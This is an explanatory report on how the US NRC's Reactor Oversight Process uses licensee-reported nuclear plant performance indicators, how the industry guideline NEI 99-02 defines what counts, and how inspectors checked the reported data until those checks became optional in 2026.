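# How the NRC checks the performance indicators that nuclear plants report

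## What plants report to the NRC and what depends on it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear reactors. Every quarter, the companies that hold its operating licenses, called licensees, send it data on each plant's unexpected shutdowns, safety equipment failures, cooling water leaks, and emergency drill results. The plant's performance indicators (PIs) are calculated from these data, and the NRC compares them with fixed thresholds. A plant gets a standard minimum of inspection if its indicators stay within the thresholds and inspectors find nothing serious, and more inspection if an indicator crosses a threshold.

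Licensees collect the data themselves, so the NRC needs some way of knowing that it is right. From 2000 until 2026, Inspection Procedure (IP) 71151 required NRC inspectors to compare samples of the reported data with plant records. On 25 March 2026, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners who head the agency approved ending this requirement. The staff had argued that the checks turned up few errors of consequence. A new edition of the *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) took effect on 1 July, and on 1 September the agency marked IP 71151 "Reference Only" in *Change Notice 26-038* (2026). Licensees still report the data, which still helps determine how closely the NRC inspects each plant. Inspectors may still check it while following a plant's day-to-day condition, but they no longer have to complete any samples.

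### The oversight system that began in 2000

The indicators are part of the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), which the NRC has used to inspect and assess operating reactors since April 2000. It replaced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), which, according to the NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), was seen as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency. The NRC's *Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* (2000), the notice that introduced the reporting, mentions complaints about oversight from the agency's own internal reviews, committees of Congress, the nuclear industry and public interest groups. In January 1999 the staff proposed a replacement that would rely less on opinion and focus inspections on the parts of a plant where a failure carries the most risk.

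The industry proposed that licensees submit performance data to make the assessment more objective. The NRC tested the new process, including the reporting, at nine reactor sites from June through November 1999. It set 2 April 2000 as the start date for all operating plants except D.C. Cook and Browns Ferry 1, which had both been shut down for a long time. The first reports were due on 21 April and covered January to March. By then the agency had dropped two indicators, one on leakage from the containment and one on the unavailability of a type of emergency cooling system.

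The ROP divides safe operation into seven areas, or cornerstones. Four of them concern the reactor:

- Initiating events: preventing upsets that could challenge the safety systems.
- Mitigating systems: the ability of the safety systems to respond to an accident.
- Barrier integrity: the fuel cladding, the reactor coolant system and the containment, which keep radioactive material in.
- Emergency preparedness: the licensee's ability to respond to an emergency.

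Occupational radiation safety concerns the exposure of workers, and public radiation safety concerns releases that could harm people or the environment outside the plant. The seventh cornerstone, physical protection, covers sabotage and unauthorized access. The NRC staff kept all seven when they reviewed the whole system before the 2026 changes.

### The 17 indicators

The January 2025 edition of the NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (IP 71151, 2024) lists 17 indicators, with at least one for every cornerstone. The scrams in the first rows of the table are rapid shutdowns of the nuclear reaction, either automatic or manual. Critical hours are hours during which the reactor sustains a chain reaction.

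| Cornerstone | Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | IE01 Unplanned scrams | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours |
| | IE03 Unplanned power changes | Unplanned changes in reactor power per 7,000 critical hours |
| | IE04 Unplanned scrams with complications | Scrams that count as complicated under the industry's reporting guideline |
| Mitigating systems | MS05 Safety system functional failures | Reportable events affecting a safety system's ability to do its job |
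| | MS06 Emergency AC power | Reliability and availability of the backup electricity supply |
| | MS07 High pressure injection | The same for systems that force water into a reactor still at high pressure |
| | MS08 Heat removal | The same for systems that carry heat away after a shutdown |
| | MS09 Residual heat removal | The same for systems that remove the heat the fuel goes on producing |
| | MS10 Cooling water support | The same for the water systems that cool other safety equipment |
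| Barrier integrity | BI01 Coolant activity | Radioactive iodine in the reactor's cooling water, against the plant's limit |
| | BI02 Coolant leak rate | Leakage from the reactor coolant system |
| Emergency preparedness | EP01 Drill and exercise performance | How often staff classify an emergency, notify authorities and recommend protective actions correctly and on time |
| | EP02 Drill participation | Share of key emergency staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event in the last eight quarters |
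| | EP04 Facility and equipment readiness | Losses of emergency facilities or equipment for over 168 hours with no substitute measure |
| Occupational radiation safety | OR01 Exposure control | Lapses in control of high radiation areas, and unplanned exposures |
| Public radiation safety | PR01 Effluent occurrences | Occurrences involving releases of radioactive liquid or gas |
| Physical protection | PP01 Security equipment | Performance of security equipment for the plant's protected area |

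Seven thousand hours is about 80 percent of a year, so the first two indicators come close to a yearly count for a plant that runs most of the time. Because they are rates, months of shutdown alone do not make a plant look better. MS06 to MS10 are five versions of one calculation, the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI), which estimates how much equipment failures and downtime have changed the risk of damage to the reactor core. The NRC does not consider the index valid for new large reactors with passive safety systems, such as the AP1000, so those plants have 12 indicators.

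The list leaves out most of what can go wrong at a plant. No indicator detects an error in an engineering calculation, a modification that weakens a safety system, or a licensee's habit of not fixing known problems. To find these, the NRC relies on its baseline inspection program, the minimum set of inspections that every plant receives regardless of performance. The NRC (2019) explained in an earlier edition that, when it decides what to include in the program, it notes for each area whether an indicator applies and what else inspections may need to cover.

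For example, when a scram occurs, the indicator records only that the shutdown happened. Inspectors examine how operators and equipment performed during it, using a separate procedure for following up events.

Resident inspectors do much of this inspection. The NRC permanently stations at least two at each plant, where they observe operations daily and can respond quickly to events. Inspectors from the regional offices visit to cover more specialized subjects. Before the 2026 reductions, NRC staff estimated that the baseline program took 2,012 hours a year at a site with two pressurized water reactors, a common American design.

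### Colors and the Action Matrix

The ROP rates indicators and inspection findings on the same four-color scale, although they are very different kinds of evidence. Green means that performance is within the expected range. For inspection findings, the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) equates Green with very low safety significance, White with low, Yellow with moderate and Red with high. An indicator's color depends on which thresholds it has crossed. The NRC intends to consider a similar range of actions whether a plant crosses an indicator threshold or an inspection threshold.

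The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how to respond to the colors. Every plant is in one of the table's columns, and each non-Green indicator or finding that affects the choice of column is an input. The columns work as follows in the May 2026 revision.

| Column | What puts a plant there | NRC response | Who meets the licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All inputs Green, apart from White findings that the licensee identified itself | Baseline inspections only | No special meeting |
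| 2. Regulatory response | Any other White input | Baseline plus supplemental inspection IP 95001 | Branch chief or division director |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow input | Baseline plus the broader IP 95002 | Head of the NRC region, or a delegate |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | More than one Yellow input, or one Red | Baseline plus IP 95003, and a letter fixing the licensee's commitments | The NRC's top staff official, or a delegate; also the commissioners |
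| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect public health and safety | Shutdown order | The NRC's top staff official, or a delegate; also the commissioners |

A further column covers plants that are already shut down with performance problems and that the NRC oversees under a separate process.

The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) records new entry conditions for Columns 2, 3 and 4, and a new allowance for White findings that a licensee identifies itself. The allowance covers only inspection findings, so a White indicator still moves a plant out of Column 1, even though the licensee supplied the number. However, White inputs alone, no matter how many, now move a plant no further than Column 2.

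### What a White indicator sets in motion

Suppose several scrams between January and March move a plant's first indicator from Green to White. The licensee's report reaches the NRC about 21 April. Before then, the regional office may plan an inspection and talk informally with the licensee, but the plant changes column only after the NRC receives, reviews and posts the final data. The region holds its quarterly review within five weeks of the end of March and normally sends the licensee an assessment letter within two weeks after that. The White indicator then counts from 1 January, the first day of the quarter, together with any other input open during those three months.

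The plant is now in Column 2. The NRC expects the licensee to enter the problem in its corrective action program (its database of plant problems and what it did about them) and to work out the causes. If several White inputs fall under the same cornerstone, the licensee must also look for what they have in common. Inspectors review that work under IP 95001, and afterwards an NRC manager discusses the deficiencies and the planned corrections with the licensee.

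An improved indicator does not by itself return a plant to Column 1. Old events drop out of an indicator's calculation over time, so the indicator may return to Green before the inspection takes place. The NRC then opens a "parallel finding" of the indicator's earlier color, which keeps the plant in Column 2 until the licensee has satisfied the inspectors. In one NRC example, an indicator turns White in the second quarter and Green in the third, but the plant returns to Column 1 only in the fourth, effective on the date of the inspectors' closing meeting. If an indicator is still White after a successful inspection, the public website continues to show it as White, but it no longer counts in the Action Matrix. If it then worsens to Yellow, the plant moves to Column 3.

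A single equipment failure can both push an indicator over its threshold and lead to a White inspection finding. To avoid counting the failure twice, the NRC recalculates the indicator without it. If the indicator would still be White, it and the finding both count as inputs; otherwise only the finding does. The NRC makes no such correction between two indicators, so one failure that turns both White counts as two inputs.

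Few plants get into this position. For 2025 the NRC placed 90 of the country's 95 operating reactors in the highest performance category, according to the trade publication RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026). The NRC staff calculate that the average yearly number of non-Green indicators fell by 86 percent from 2000–2014 to 2015–2024. They also report that every non-Green indicator of the last ten years involved transients, which are disturbances in a plant's operation.

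The staff take the decline as a sign that plants are performing better. Self-reported numbers could not establish this alone, but other evidence supports this interpretation. The average yearly number of scrams since 2020 is roughly half that of the ROP's first five years, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. The yearly number of accident precursors (events or equipment conditions that the NRC identifies as higher risk) has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Because nearly every indicator is Green, most small reporting errors would not change an indicator's color. But when a plant is close to a threshold, one event more or less can determine whether it faces a supplemental inspection.

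### Voluntary reports, binding accuracy

No regulation requires licensees to submit indicator data. In its March 2000 notice, the NRC called the reporting voluntary and asked for no formal response. It therefore did not carry out a backfit analysis, the review of new requirements for plants that already have a license. The indicator program depended on licensees choosing to take part. They had reason to, because the NRC expected the data to let it reduce inspection. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, had told the agency that reactor licensees supported the new process and intended to participate.

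Federal regulations (10 CFR 50.9) require the information that a licensee provides to the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects." This rule applies to indicator data even though licensees submit them voluntarily, and inaccurate data can lead to enforcement. The NRC repeats this in the plant status guidance that inspectors now use for any optional checks, so the licensee's duty did not change when the required samples ended.

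The rules for counting have a weaker legal standing. They come from NEI 99-02, a guideline that NEI publishes and the NRC has accepted. The NRC describes them as standards that licensees have imposed on themselves and that "do not constitute regulatory requirements," but it expects licensees to make a reasonable, good-faith effort to follow them. Misreading the guideline therefore does not itself violate a regulation, but a licensee that sends the NRC a materially wrong number as a result may have violated 10 CFR 50.9.

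## How a plant counts events under the industry guideline

Before a plant counts a shutdown in the NRC's indicators, its staff follow the industry guideline, NEI 99-02, to decide whether the shutdown was unplanned, whether the reactor was critical at the time, and whether an exception applies. The guideline's wording can determine a plant's color rating, so it matters who writes it and how the NRC accepts it.

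### Who writes the guideline

An NEI task force wrote the first version of NEI 99-02 with NRC staff, according to the acknowledgements in Revision 7, NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013). A later NEI group, the ROP Task Force, maintains the text. Its members come from NEI's member utilities, from vendors, and from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety organization. The NRC's web page *Performance Indicator Guidance* describes NEI 99-02 as a joint product of NEI and the NRC that NEI publishes.

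The NRC accepts the guideline one revision at a time. For example, it endorsed Revision 2 in a notice to licensees and set 1 January 2002 as the start of data collection under the new text. It also promised in the notice that later changes would go through a formal process in which stakeholders could comment. Licensees and inspectors use the most recently accepted revision, together with any FAQs approved since. An FAQ here is a formal question about a particular case or rule, and its approved answer has the same standing as the guideline's text.

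Revision 7 applied to data from 1 October 2013 to 31 December 2024. During that time the NRC and the industry settled more than 50 FAQs, so by the end a plant had to read the 2013 text alongside those answers. Revision 8, which has applied since 1 January 2025, incorporates them. The NRC's *Archived FAQs* has 53 entries for FAQs that went into Revision 8. Of these, 24 concern the three indicators for scrams, complicated scrams and power changes, even though such events are conspicuous and easy to date.

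The NRC commented on Revision 8 over more than a year. NEI (2023) outlined the draft at a public meeting in July 2023 and planned to submit it to the agency that summer. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2024) lists a marked-up draft and a separate document of comments and questions among the related documents for a March 2024 meeting. NEI (2024) reported that the industry had addressed 23 comments from NRC staff by late September. The final text was public by 17 December, according to *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2024).

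NEI's September summary of the nearly finished draft gives these main changes from Revision 7:

- Emergency preparedness: NEI largely rewrote the section. It retired the indicator for the reliability of public warning sirens and brought in the one for emergency facilities and equipment, which plants had begun reporting as a pilot in the first quarter of 2024.
- Complicated scrams: new text defines the "initial transient" that follows a scram, adapts the criteria to the AP1000 reactor, and clarifies when the main supply of water to the steam system counts as available.
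- Unplanned power changes: the draft has clearer rules for unrelated problems that come up while a plant is already reducing power on purpose.
- MSPI: NEI reorganized the section and its two technical appendices.

None of the listed changes alters the formulas or thresholds for scrams and power changes. Most of the revision consists of answers the NRC had already approved, and the replacement of the siren indicator had gone to the commissioners.

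### From the plant log to the public website

Suppose a reactor scrams on 14 May. The operators record the time in the control room log, and the licensee opens an entry in its corrective action program. After the quarter ends on 30 June, the staff responsible for the indicators add up the unplanned scrams and the critical hours for April, May and June. The reactor could have run for at most 2,184 hours in those 91 days. If the scram kept it shut down for four days, the licensee reports one scram and 2,088 critical hours.

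The licensee dates most events by when it identified the failure or deficiency. This may be long after the problem began, because engineers sometimes need weeks of calculation to show that equipment would not have worked. But the licensee dates safety system functional failures by the date of the licensee event report.

NEI says licensees should apply "standard commercial quality practices" to the data and prescribes no special audit before submission, reasoning that the data fall under the accuracy rule in 10 CFR 50.9. Each company therefore decides how many people review the numbers and how closely. Plants prepare the file with the Industry Reporting and Information System, software run by INPO that replaced an older system.

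Under Revision 7, the licensee emails the NRC a text file for each reactor by 21 July, or by the next federal working day if the 21st falls on a weekend or holiday. The file contains the quarter's raw counts and any changes to earlier counts. The NRC generally sends the file back within two business days so that the licensee can check it against the original for transmission errors. This check cannot reveal a scram that the plant left out of the original file. The licensee has four business days from the original submission to report a problem.

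The licensee can attach comments. The NRC publishes them with the data, so NEI wants them to be brief and understandable to the general public. The licensee should comment when an indicator has crossed a threshold, when the licensee is revising old data, or when a pending FAQ could change a number. It should also comment if it avoided an unplanned power change only because the NRC agreed not to enforce a license condition for a time. That case isn't counted, so the indicator's color won't reflect it.

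After the NRC processes the data, each indicator appears with its color on the plant's public page. The legend of the NRC's *Quarterly Performance Summary* also has codes for indicators that lack enough data, unusual plant designs, and data the agency has marked as discrepant.

Suppose a licensee discovers in August that it misreported the critical hours. If the old and new values of the indicator fall in the same color band, the licensee can include the correction in its October report with a brief explanation. If the correction moves the indicator across a threshold, the licensee should send an amended report as soon as practical, without waiting for the end of the quarter. The NRC stated in an FAQ posted in January 2001 that licensees must revise the data whatever the cause of the error, including willful acts. Licensees do not have to recount old events under new rules, as long as they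 followed the revision and the FAQs in force at the time.

### When a shutdown counts as an unplanned scram

Under Revision 7, a scram is a rapid shutdown by any means, such as inserting the control rods or adding boron. It is unplanned unless it was an intentional part of a planned operation or test under a normal operating or test procedure. A scram that the operators did not intend therefore counts, even if they knew their work was likely to cause one.

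The reactor must also be critical, a condition that typically begins when a licensed operator declares it so. The indicator uses the previous four quarters:

**Indicator = (unplanned scrams while critical × 7,000) ÷ critical hours**

A value above 3.0 is White, above 6.0 Yellow and above 25.0 Red. If a reactor was critical for 7,800 hours, which is all but 40 days of a 365-day year, three scrams give 3 × 7,000 ÷ 7,800 = 2.69, which is Green. A fourth gives 3.59, which is White. If the licensee and the resident inspector disagree over whether the fourth event was an unplanned scram, the indicator's color depends on how that disagreement is resolved.

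NEI rounds the result to one decimal place, the same precision as the thresholds. The table shows how the value for a given number of scrams changes with the number of critical hours.

| Critical hours in four quarters | 1 scram | 2 scrams | 3 scrams | 4 scrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,760 (a full year) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 7,800 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 6,800 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
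| 4,200 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 2,400 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 11.7 |

Four scrams in a year put any reactor at White or worse, even one that ran all year. Three are enough if the reactor had a long outage, and two are enough if it was critical for less than about half the year. A Red rating is unlikely, since a reactor that was critical for 7,800 hours would need 28 scrams to reach it.

For a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the four quarters, the NRC shows "N/A" instead of a value, although the licensee still reports the scrams and the hours. NEI explains that a small denominator can make the rate misleadingly high. The cutoff also prevents a single scram from turning the indicator White, since one scram in 2,400 hours gives 2.9. However, a plant that runs for only three months of the year gets no color from this indicator, even if it scrams repeatedly.

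Several exceptions reduce the count. Plants commonly end a planned shutdown by lowering the power gradually and then tripping the reactor by hand. That trip does not count if the operators make it at 35 percent power or less under normal procedures. Scrams that are part of a test do not count either, nor do shutdowns ahead of an external threat such as a tornado. But when the power grid failed in the summer of 2003 and several reactors scrammed, the NRC ruled that those scrams counted, even though the cause was outside the plants.

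Exceptions of this kind depend heavily on the plant's own procedures. In a case described in a 2001 FAQ, operators planned to trip a reactor at 25 percent power but tripped it at 28 percent because they believed equipment was about to fail. The scram counted because the plant's shutdown procedure specified 25 percent. The speed of a shutdown can also matter. At Oconee 3 in December 2004, a control system shut down the reactor after a software error, but the event did not count as a scram because the system moved the rods at normal speed.

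### Unplanned power changes and the 72-hour test

The second indicator counts unplanned power changes, other than scrams, of more than 20 percent of full power. It uses the same formula over the same four quarters. White begins above 6.0, and there is no Yellow or Red. At 7,800 critical hours, six changes give 5.4 and seven give 6.3. NEI says these changes are not themselves significant for risk, but it treats the indicator as a possible early warning of events that are.

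A power change counts as unplanned if it began less than 72 hours after the discovery of an off-normal condition and the plant needed the change to resolve that condition. Uncontrolled swings of more than 20 percent also count unless they are an expected part of a planned operation. NEI chose 72 hours because that is the typical time needed to assess a problem and to prepare and approve the paperwork for a repair. The limit applies however well or poorly the plant planned the repair, so a power change that began two days after the discovery counts even if the planning was thorough.

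A power reduction must exceed 20 percent to count, so a drop from 100 to 80 percent does not count but a drop to 79 percent does. Instruments can disagree by more than one percentage point. Licensees should use the reading by which they control the plant, but an event at the Columbia plant in March 2008 led to a question about what this means, which is included in the NRC's *Draft FAQs* (2008). One discussion in the NRC's *FAQs by PI* suggests that a 15-minute average may suit a slow, controlled reduction but may be the wrong guide in a fast transient, when operators watch instruments that respond at once. The choice of reading can therefore determine whether a brief dip exceeded 20 percent. The threshold also gives a licensee that could do a repair at either 78 or 81 percent power a small reason to choose 81.

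The timing test gives plants a stronger incentive to delay. A plant that discovers a leaking valve on Monday morning and reduces power on Wednesday adds one to its count. If it waits until Thursday afternoon, it adds nothing. Recording an earlier discovery time would have the same effect as waiting longer, so NEI expects licensees to have objective evidence of when they discovered the problem and when they reduced power, such as logs, meeting minutes or corrective action documents. A plant also can't always wait, because its license sets deadlines for shutting down when certain safety equipment is out of service.

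Conditions that worsen slowly are harder to classify. If a licensee has known about one for 72 hours and has planned to reduce power when it reaches a set limit, the reduction does not count. The reduction does count if the condition then suddenly gets much worse and the operators have to react quickly. If the licensee had made no plan, the sudden change starts a new 72-hour period. Plants therefore benefit from planning ahead, but someone has to judge whether a change was sudden.

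Classification matters as much as timing, because one fault can enter the scram indicator, the power-change indicator or neither. Imagine a cooling problem that requires a full-power reactor to shut down:

- The operators scram it at once. The plant adds one unplanned scram, toward a White threshold of 3.0.
- The operators lower the power that day and trip the reactor at 30 percent under the normal shutdown procedure. The plant adds one unplanned power change, toward a White threshold of 6.0.
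- The operators wait more than 72 hours and then shut down in the same way. The plant adds nothing.

A scram disturbs the plant more than a gradual shutdown does, so penalizing scrams more heavily is sensible where conditions permit a gradual shutdown. The danger is that an operator who should scram immediately knows that a slower shutdown would carry a smaller penalty. The industry has acknowledged this type of problem. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) recalls that an earlier indicator, for scrams with loss of normal heat removal, raised concerns about unintended effects on operators' decisions, and that the NRC replaced it. However, an incentive does not prove that anyone acted on it, and a count alone would not show whether an operator had.

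When a power reduction ends in a scram, only the scram counts if the same problem caused both. If operators reduce power to repair a component and an unrelated loss of vacuum then forces a scram, both events count. Two errors in quick succession also count separately. For example, if an operator opens the wrong breaker, so that power falls by more than 20 percent, and then closes it without following a procedure, so that power rises by more than 20 percent, the plant counts two unplanned power changes.

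Other exceptions cover power reductions that the grid operator requests and some environmental events. Jellyfish or ice at a plant's water intake may qualify. If the plant has seen the problem before and it follows a pattern, the exception applies only if the licensee has modified the plant to prevent a recurrence, or monitors for the condition and has a specific procedure for it rather than just a general emergency procedure. This requirement favors safety, because a plant can keep such reductions out of its count by preparing for a known hazard. Repairs made during a planned reduction do not count either, even if they would have required a reduction on their own. A plant can therefore save several small faults for the same outage, which may be efficient maintenance but also lowers its count.

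### Drill performance as a percentage

Scrams and power changes are unwanted events, so a lower value is better. The indicator for drill and exercise performance works the other way. Each classification, notification or protective recommendation that emergency staff have to make is an opportunity, and the indicator is the share that they got right and on time over the previous eight quarters:

**Indicator = (timely and accurate actions ÷ opportunities) × 100**

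The indicator is White below 90 percent and Yellow below 70 percent, and it has no Red band. A plant with 54 successes in 60 opportunities scores 90.0 percent and stays Green. One fewer success would lower the score to 88.3 percent and turn the indicator White, so a single disputed event can decide the color, as it can with scrams.

But a plant can raise a poor percentage with further successes, while it has no comparable way to offset a scram. If the plant with 53 successes holds more drills and succeeds at all 20 new opportunities, its score becomes 73 out of 80, or 91.3 percent. More running time lowers the scram rate, but a year has only 8,760 hours, and each scram stays in the calculation for four quarters.

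The NRC wants emergency organizations to practice more, so it is partly a benefit that a plant can dilute past failures with new drills. But the percentage does not reflect how hard each drill was. A scram happens whether or not the plant has arranged to measure it, whereas the licensee schedules most drills, writes their scenarios and scores the results. The licensee can raise the percentage by adding simple opportunities as well as by training people better.

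Disputes over this indicator are about what counts as an opportunity and what counts as a success. One FAQ that NEI incorporated in Revision 8 addresses whether automated notifications earn credit, and another addresses how to count the opportunities from a real emergency when the plant later retracts its notification to the NRC. What counts as accurate also depends on the guideline's definition. Revision 7 gave all the listed entries on the notification form equal weight, although authorities need only some of them to decide how to protect people. A small clerical error could therefore count against a plant as much as a mistake about the direction of a release.

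### Should the industry write its own rules?

The obvious objection to this arrangement is that the companies whose plants are being measured draft the guideline through NEI, which represents them. Each licensee has an interest in definitions that keep its indicators Green. If the guideline made an exception for a certain kind of manual scram, for example, the count would be lower at every plant that has such scrams, even if every licensee reported accurately.

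NEI cannot put a revision of the guideline into use on its own. NRC staff take part in the drafting, comment on the text and decide whether to accept it. The NRC's own *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2025) explains why each indicator exists and how the agency chose the thresholds. The industry contributes knowledge that the NRC would otherwise have to ask for, such as how operators at different plants normally complete a shutdown.

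The review can change the text, as it did for Revision 8. NEI wanted to add examples of manual scrams that would not count. Some were scrams made after a plant had disconnected its generator from the grid in order to shut down. Others were scrams during tests after major turbine maintenance, when engineers expect some rubbing and vibration. NEI took the examples out of the draft after NRC staff raised questions about them at a public meeting in August 2024. The NRC had not settled whether such scrams should count, and NEI planned to bring the examples back for discussion after Revision 8 came out.

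Acceptance by the NRC is a weaker safeguard than rules written by an independent body would be, because the agency helps produce the document it accepts. Since reporting is voluntary, the agency also needs licensees to agree to the definitions and would have difficulty imposing stricter ones alone. Outsiders have a limited role. In its notice for the August meeting, *Discussion on Proposed Changes to NEI 99-02 "Performance Indicators" for Revision 8* (2024), the NRC told the public they could watch, ask questions and comment after the main business, but it was not actively seeking comments toward regulatory decisions. About 65 people attended the oversight meeting that November, most from the NRC. Benney lists one from a public interest group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and three whose affiliation the agency did not know.

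The industry can also propose removing an indicator. In April 2026 Riti, writing for NEI, recommended that the NRC retire the indicator for unplanned scrams with complications. The recommendation has some merit. The indicator accounted for four of the eight FAQs submitted since 2022, and its threshold identifies plants that stand out from the industry average but has no calculated link to the risk of core damage. The ordinary scram count already includes every complicated scram, and NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram.

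Judging by the thresholds, the indicator for complicated scrams seems to add to the NRC's response, although Riti concludes that it adds nothing. Two complicated scrams within four quarters turn it White. At 7,800 critical hours, the same two events give 1.8 on the ordinary scram indicator, which is Green. Without the separate indicator, the plant would move to Column 2 only if inspectors found a deficiency serious enough to count as a separate input. If the NRC agrees to the proposal, the change would appear first in an FAQ and then in the next revision of NEI 99-02.

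## How inspectors compare reported counts with plant records

A reported count can be wrong because the plant never recorded an event, someone entered a number incorrectly, or the staff misread the counting rules. Until 2026, NRC inspectors looked for such errors every year by following IP 71151, which set a minimum check for each indicator. The NRC has since made the checks optional, and inspectors record any time they spend on them under plant status.

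The NRC's *Technical Basis for Inspection Program* (2019) describes verification as a "sampling" of the data and not a validation of the indicator's value, so even the required checks did not prove that a number was right. Inspectors had to look at plant records themselves rather than accept the licensee's own review of its data. Accuracy mattered because the NRC inspects an area less when an indicator measures it well, so a wrong number could hide a problem that inspectors were not looking for closely.

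### The steps of a verification

Inspectors checked every indicator once a year. In the January 2025 edition of IP 71151, the NRC called one check of one indicator a "sample," although the inspector also read a sample of records during each check. Eleven indicators needed a check at each reactor, while the five for emergency preparedness and radiation safety needed only one per site. A site with one reactor needed 16 samples a year and a site with two needed 27, plus the security indicator in both cases. The NRC estimated that the whole set would take 19 to 23 hours a year at a one-reactor site, or little more than an hour per indicator.

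In the 2004 edition, the NRC divided the work by subject. Resident inspectors checked two or three of the reactor indicators each quarter, and regional specialists usually checked the rest during a yearly visit.

The inspector next decided what period of data to check. The first time an indicator was verified, or the first time a site was, the inspector was to check all the data behind the reported value. This meant four quarters of scrams and critical hours for the scram indicator, and eight quarters of drills for drill performance. In later years the inspector checked only the data reported since the last verification, and read only some of the records behind it.

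A full first check makes sense because a misread definition would affect every later quarter. But a licensee can also start making mistakes when it changes its software or the staff who compile the data, and the NRC's examples of when to repeat the full check did not include such changes. The indicator for emergency facilities and equipment was new in January 2025, so it needed a full first check at every plant. The NRC marked the whole procedure "Reference Only" 20 months later.

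The inspector then pulled the records. Many were licensee event reports (LERs), which federal regulations require for certain events. The table gives the main comparison for each indicator except the five MSPI indicators, which need a longer, separate check, and security, for which the NRC withholds details that could help an attacker.

| Indicator | Main records | What the inspector looked for |
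|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | LERs, operating logs | The same number of scrams in both reports, and correct critical hours |
| Unplanned power changes | Operating logs, corrective action records | Correct classification of each change, and correct critical hours |
| Complicated scrams | LERs, operating logs | Scrams that met the definition but were missing from the count |
| Safety system functional failures | LERs | The same number of failures in both reports |
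| Coolant activity | Chemistry analyses | Any result above the maximum reported for the month |
| Coolant leak rate | Daily leakage measurements | Agreement with the reported leakage |
| Drill performance | Records of drills, exercises and real events | The right number of opportunities, and successes that were timely and accurate |
| Drill participation | Staff lists, attendance records | Everyone in a key position, and proof that sampled people took part |
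| Facility and equipment readiness | Corrective action records | Losses of over 168 hours with no substitute measure |
| Exposure control | Exit records from radiation areas, corrective action records | Lapses or unplanned exposures missing from the count |
| Effluent occurrences | Corrective action records, LERs, annual release reports | Occurrences missing from the count |

Recalculating the indicator is usually easy, since the licensee reports raw counts and the formula is fixed. Errors in the inputs are harder to see. For example, a plant that reports three scrams and 7,000 critical hours over four quarters has a value of exactly 3.0, which is Green. If the licensee counted every scram but forgot to subtract five days of shutdown, the control room logs would show only 6,880 critical hours. The value would then be 3.05, which rounds up to 3.1 and is White. In 2004 the NRC asked inspectors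 to check critical hours only if the indicator was close enough to a threshold for an error to matter, but the January 2025 edition of its instructions requires the check every time.

Finally, the inspector wrote up the result. When there were no errors, the 2004 edition required an entry that named the indicator, the period and the records checked, and stated that the inspector had found no problems with accuracy or completeness. For a hypothetical plant, the inspector might record comparing the unplanned scrams reported for April 2003 to March 2004 with LERs and operating logs and finding no problems. If the licensee had no new data to report, the inspector confirmed that none was due and recorded that.

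Under the 2004 rules, inspectors also left most small errors out of their reports. They discussed these errors with the licensee and made sure the licensee corrected the data, but wrote about them only if they could move the indicator across a threshold. Published reports from those years therefore don't reliably show how often licensees made minor mistakes.

### Comparing the count with a second report

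Inspectors can compare the entire scram count with licensee event reports (LERs), which licensees must write whether or not they take part in the indicator program. A plant has so few scrams in a year that the inspector can look at every one. If the LERs describe four scrams and the indicator includes three, the licensee has to explain the difference. It may have a good reason, for example that the reactor was not critical at the time of the fourth.

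The comparison is good at finding scrams missing from the quarterly file. It is less likely to catch a mistake that affects both reports, because the same company writes them. This risk is small for scrams, since resident inspectors work at the plant and are unlikely to overlook a sudden shutdown.

Classifying a scram takes more work than counting it. In Revision 7 of the industry guideline, NEI (2013) gives six questions that decide whether a scram at a pressurized water reactor was complicated:

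- Did two or more control rods fail to insert fully?
- Did the turbine fail to trip?
- Did an electrical bus that supplies safety equipment lose power, with neither the backup system nor the control room restoring it within ten minutes?
- Did the plant receive a safety injection signal, which starts emergency cooling?
- Was the main feedwater system, the normal water supply to the steam generators, unavailable and impossible to recover under approved procedures?
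- Did the operators have to enter another emergency procedure to complete their response?

An LER might include only the fact that a bus lost power. The inspector should be able to find the times in the operating log and work out whether the loss lasted nine minutes or eleven. Checking feedwater takes more judgment. Under Revision 7, operators should be able to restore it within about 30 minutes of recognizing the need, using normal equipment lineups and approved procedures. If they had to repair something first, the scram counts as complicated.

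A plant's own records sometimes disagree with each other. The NRC's archived FAQs include a case from Salem 2, where a control rod dropped into the core during low-power tests on 23 November 2003 and the operators tripped the reactor. The inspectors thought this was an unplanned scram, partly because the only relevant entry in the control room log described the reactor as critical. PSEG, the licensee, had left it out of the count because data from the plant computer showed that the reactor was already subcritical. The FAQ's final answer supported PSEG, so an inspector who checked the report only against the log would have wrongly concluded that the count was too low.

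### Sampling plant records

Inspectors have no single report to check unplanned power changes against, so they have to piece the events together from several kinds of records. Suppose a plant lowers its power from 100 to 70 percent at 2 p.m. on 9 June to repair a valve. The licensee doesn't count the change because it says operators discovered the leak at 10 a.m. on 6 June, 76 hours earlier. The inspector can look for the first mention of the leak in the log, the corrective action program and the repair order. If the first mention in all three is at 10 a.m. on 7 June, only 52 hours passed before the power change, and it should count unless the licensee has other evidence of the earlier discovery.

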